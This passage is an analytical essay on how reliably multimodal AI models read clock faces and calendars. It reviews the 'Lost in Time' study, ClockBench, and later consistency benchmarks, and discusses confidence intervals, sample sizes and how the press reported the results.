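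A tool can do the counting, but the model still has to read the calendar correctly, and there is much less evidence about that. *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included a calendar category in a test built from Chinese primary-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B all scored 100%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored zero. But the questions were multiple choice, and every model's score is a multiple of 20%, so the category may contain as few as five questions.

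Nobody appears to have published a retest of CalendarQA on newer models. The strongest would probably do far better than most of the original seven, since the day counts those models got wrong are now easy in text. No one has measured how reliably the newer models find the right cell in a picture of a full-year calendar.

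## How far the results show a general lack of reliability

Saxena and colleagues conclude that reasoning about time from pictures requires precise perception, calculation and logical inference, a combination that multimodal models "have not yet mastered". Their test, which they call small and preliminary, is enough to show that the seven models made many mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the models compare or how reliable AI is in general.

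### What the researchers and the press said

The University of Edinburgh (2025) linked the results to scheduling assistants, autonomous robots and tools for people with visual impairments when it announced the study. Saxena said the models had fallen short on "quite basic skills for people", and that developers needed to fix this before AI could work well in time-sensitive applications. Gema said research often emphasises complex reasoning while many systems still struggle with everyday tasks, and that it was "high time we addressed these fundamental gaps".

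The study matters most for assistive tools, because a blind person who points a phone at a station clock needs the model to read the dial. Scheduling software and robots depend less on reading pictures, since the software usually receives dates as text and a robot has an internal clock.

Gizmodo's *AI Sucks at Reading Clocks* reported that the systems read clocks correctly "less than 25% of the time". That is true of all seven models, but the figure reflects the best one, Gemini 2.0, which scored 22.58%. The average was 6.9%. Gizmodo also wrote that the models struggled with Roman numerals and stylised hands as much as with clocks that had no second hand, whereas the paper says Roman numerals and stylised hands increased errors.

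The article ends with a joke that nobody should count on AI "sticking to any deadlines". The study didn't test whether models meet deadlines, and a model doesn't need to read a clock face to meet one.

### What 62 clocks and 60 questions can support

"Lost in Time" gives no margins of error, but its counts are enough to calculate them. A 95% interval is the range of true success rates that fit an observed score reasonably well. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

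| Model | Clocks exactly right (of 62) | 95% interval | Calendar questions right (of 60) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 14 | 14–34% | 19 | 21–44% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 3–18% | 26 | 32–56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 3–15% | 28 | 35–59% |
| o1 | 3 | 2–13% | 48 | 68–88% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | 1–11% | 7 | 6–22% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 2 | 1–11% | 12 | 12–32% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0 | 0–6% | 11 | 11–30% |

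A small test can easily show that a model is unreliable. If o1's true accuracy on such calendar questions were 95%, it would score 48 or fewer out of 60 less than once in 10,000 tests. Showing that a model is reliable takes much more evidence, because even a perfect 62 out of 62 on the clocks would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

The sample is too small to support much of the ranking. GPT-4o, Claude and o1 are one clock apart from each other on exact match, so a few different images could have reversed their order. On the calendars, Claude leads GPT-4o by two questions, and even its nine-question lead over Gemini could be luck. o1's calendar lead is far too large to be luck.

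Gemini's lead on the clocks is also more secure than the slight overlap between its interval and GPT-4o's suggests, because both models saw the same images and we can compare them clock by clock. Of the clocks showing whole hours, Gemini correctly read all four that GPT-4o did, plus five more.

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the clocks were picked at random from a much larger set. But 12 of the 62 clocks show whole hours, which make up only one in sixty of the times a clock can show to the minute. Gemini got nine of its 14 correct answers on those 12 clocks. On the other 50, it was right 10% of the time, with an interval of 4–21%, which is probably a better guide to how it would do on clocks set at random, under the same strict scoring.

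The 60 calendar questions have a similar problem, because they are six questions repeated on ten calendars. A model that can't find one date may miss it repeatedly, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

### No human scores and no repeated runs

Saxena and colleagues report no human scores on their test. People would surely have done much better than the models, but it is hard to say how close they would have come to 100% under such strict scoring. We therefore can't tell which of the models' mistakes people would also have made under the same scoring.

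"Lost in Time" doesn't report repeated runs. The closed models ran on their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so the same model could give a different answer if shown the same clock again. Gemini might always read the 14 clocks it got right correctly, or some of those answers might have been lucky. Asking each question five or ten times would have shown which.

The dataset is public, and AI developers collect training data from all over the internet, so a new model could do well on ClockQA partly because it had seen the answers. This can't have affected the seven models originally tested, which came out before the dataset, but it makes the same 62 images a poor way to measure progress.

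### ClockBench

A later test called ClockBench avoids several of these problems. Alek Safar launched it in September 2025 with 180 custom-made clocks in 36 designs, and he keeps the full set private. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar tested eleven models and five people and accepted small errors, with a margin that varied by clock. A clock with only an hour hand, for example, had a wider margin than one with three hands.

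At launch, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would produce. So the poor results in "Lost in Time" weren't due only to strict scoring or a small set of images.

In ClockBench, Safar also asked the models, after each reading, to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. Models that had read the clock correctly almost always got these right. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in seeing the dial, and it weakens the idea that the models are equally poor at perception, calculation and inference.

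The best score has risen a lot since then:

| Date | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Undated, after the release of Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| Reported in September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The middle row comes from ClockBench's *Clock Bench*, a copy of the leaderboard, and the last row comes from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). There appear to be no published ClockBench scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.

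The first row isn't quite comparable with the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 13.3% in the launch results but 18.9% on the later leaderboard, probably because the launch scores left out 37 of the 180 clocks. The hands on those 37 are in positions that no real time would produce, and the correct answer is that the clock is invalid. The launch scores match whole numbers of clocks out of the other 143 (13.3% is 19 of 143), while the later scores match whole numbers out of all 180 (39.4% is 71 of 180).

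Counting the invalid clocks would also explain the small rise in the human score. A model could then score 20.6% by calling every clock invalid, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.9%. GPT-5.6 scores far above 20.6%, so most of the improvement since launch must be real.

A gap of 24 percentage points remains between GPT-5.6 and people, although Illingworth writes that the gap "shut" once clock reading became a benchmark. With 180 clocks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 is about 59% to 73%, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

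More reasoning doesn't seem to have driven the early gains. On the undated leaderboard, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, while the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. These versions differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning lowers scores. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the calendar results, where the reasoning model did best.

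Better training images are a more likely cause. Fine-tuning on a few thousand clocks has greatly improved other models, and keeping Safar's images private doesn't stop a developer from making similar ones. A high ClockBench score may therefore show only that a model has been trained to read clocks, not that it has become more reliable at simple visual tasks in general. The low scores of 2025 may also partly reflect a lack of such training.

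### AI models as clock readers

By late 2026, researchers trusted multimodal models enough to use them as measuring tools. Two studies of image generators used AI models to read the time on thousands of generated clocks.

Cazzaniga had two AI models read every clock separately. One was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other was either Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. A fixed rule then sorted each reading into a category, such as correct, 10:10 or hands swapped. The two models' readings fell into the same category for 96.0% of clocks in the main study and 97.3% in a repeat on a second platform. A third model settled most disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the remaining 20.

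Two readers can agree often and still be inaccurate, because they can make the same mistakes. If both swap the hands on a clock showing 1:50, both report about 10:09, and the rule counts them as agreeing because it puts both wrong answers in the 10:10 category. The risk is greater when the readers may have learned from similar pictures and share the same default answer.

The categories are also so broad that two readers can report quite different times and still agree that a clock is an "other error". Cazzaniga acknowledges that errors the readers share would go unnoticed, and no person had yet checked a random sample of the dials the readers agreed on.

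Güzelant and colleagues offer a better check, because they also used Yang and colleagues' purpose-built clock reader and three human annotators. They wanted to know how often their own image generator drew both hands within 6° of the requested time. The readers gave different answers:

| Reader | Clocks judged correct at quarter-hour times | Clocks judged correct at other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
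| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Purpose-built reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| People (100 images) | 75.3% | Not tested |

The generator seemed much worse at drawing times such as 7:23 than 7:15 when GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 read the clocks, but there was almost no difference when the purpose-built reader did. Most likely, the generator drew both kinds of time about equally well, and the two general-purpose models misread more of the times like 7:23.

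Rounding could account for part of this. At a quarter past, the minute hand points straight at a numeral, but it didn't at any of the additional times. A model that rounds to the nearest five minutes would read 7:23 as 7:25, which puts the minute hand 12° off and fails the test. People didn't read the additional clocks, though, so the purpose-built reader's result on them can't be checked against human readings.

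GPT-5.6's total is close to the human one even at quarter-hour times, but similar totals don't prove that the individual readings match. A reader could wrongly accept ten clocks, wrongly reject ten others and still get the correct total.

### Right on average or right every time

An average score measures how often a model is right across many questions, but someone relying on the model may need it to be right every time. In the study, o1 answered 80% of calendar questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all six questions about a calendar right only about a quarter of the time.

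Some recent tests measure reliability directly. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered each of 161 questions about scientific images three times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Some models that answered a similar number of questions correctly at least once were much less consistent.

Those questions are hard, so failing them is less surprising than misreading a clock. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. A model gets full credit for consistency only if it answers all four correctly.

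The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of individual questions correctly in a single attempt. On the stricter family measure, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 98% of the time will get all four of a set of independent questions right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and one that is right 96% of the time will do so about 85% of the time. The lower family scores are therefore about what we should expect from the averages, and aren't evidence of a separate weakness. They do show how quickly a small error rate adds up when a task has several steps.

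Each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family of questions, so their remaining errors look like lapses in skills they have. The seven models in "Lost in Time" seem different, since all of them misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00. But a single attempt can't show whether they would always have failed.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. These results cover a much wider range of questions and far newer models, and they support the concern that Saxena and Gema raised about simple tasks.

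Kelly and colleagues' exam can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in ordinary use, because they kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. A random set of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors, just as a random set of clock times would contain fewer whole hours than ClockQA does.
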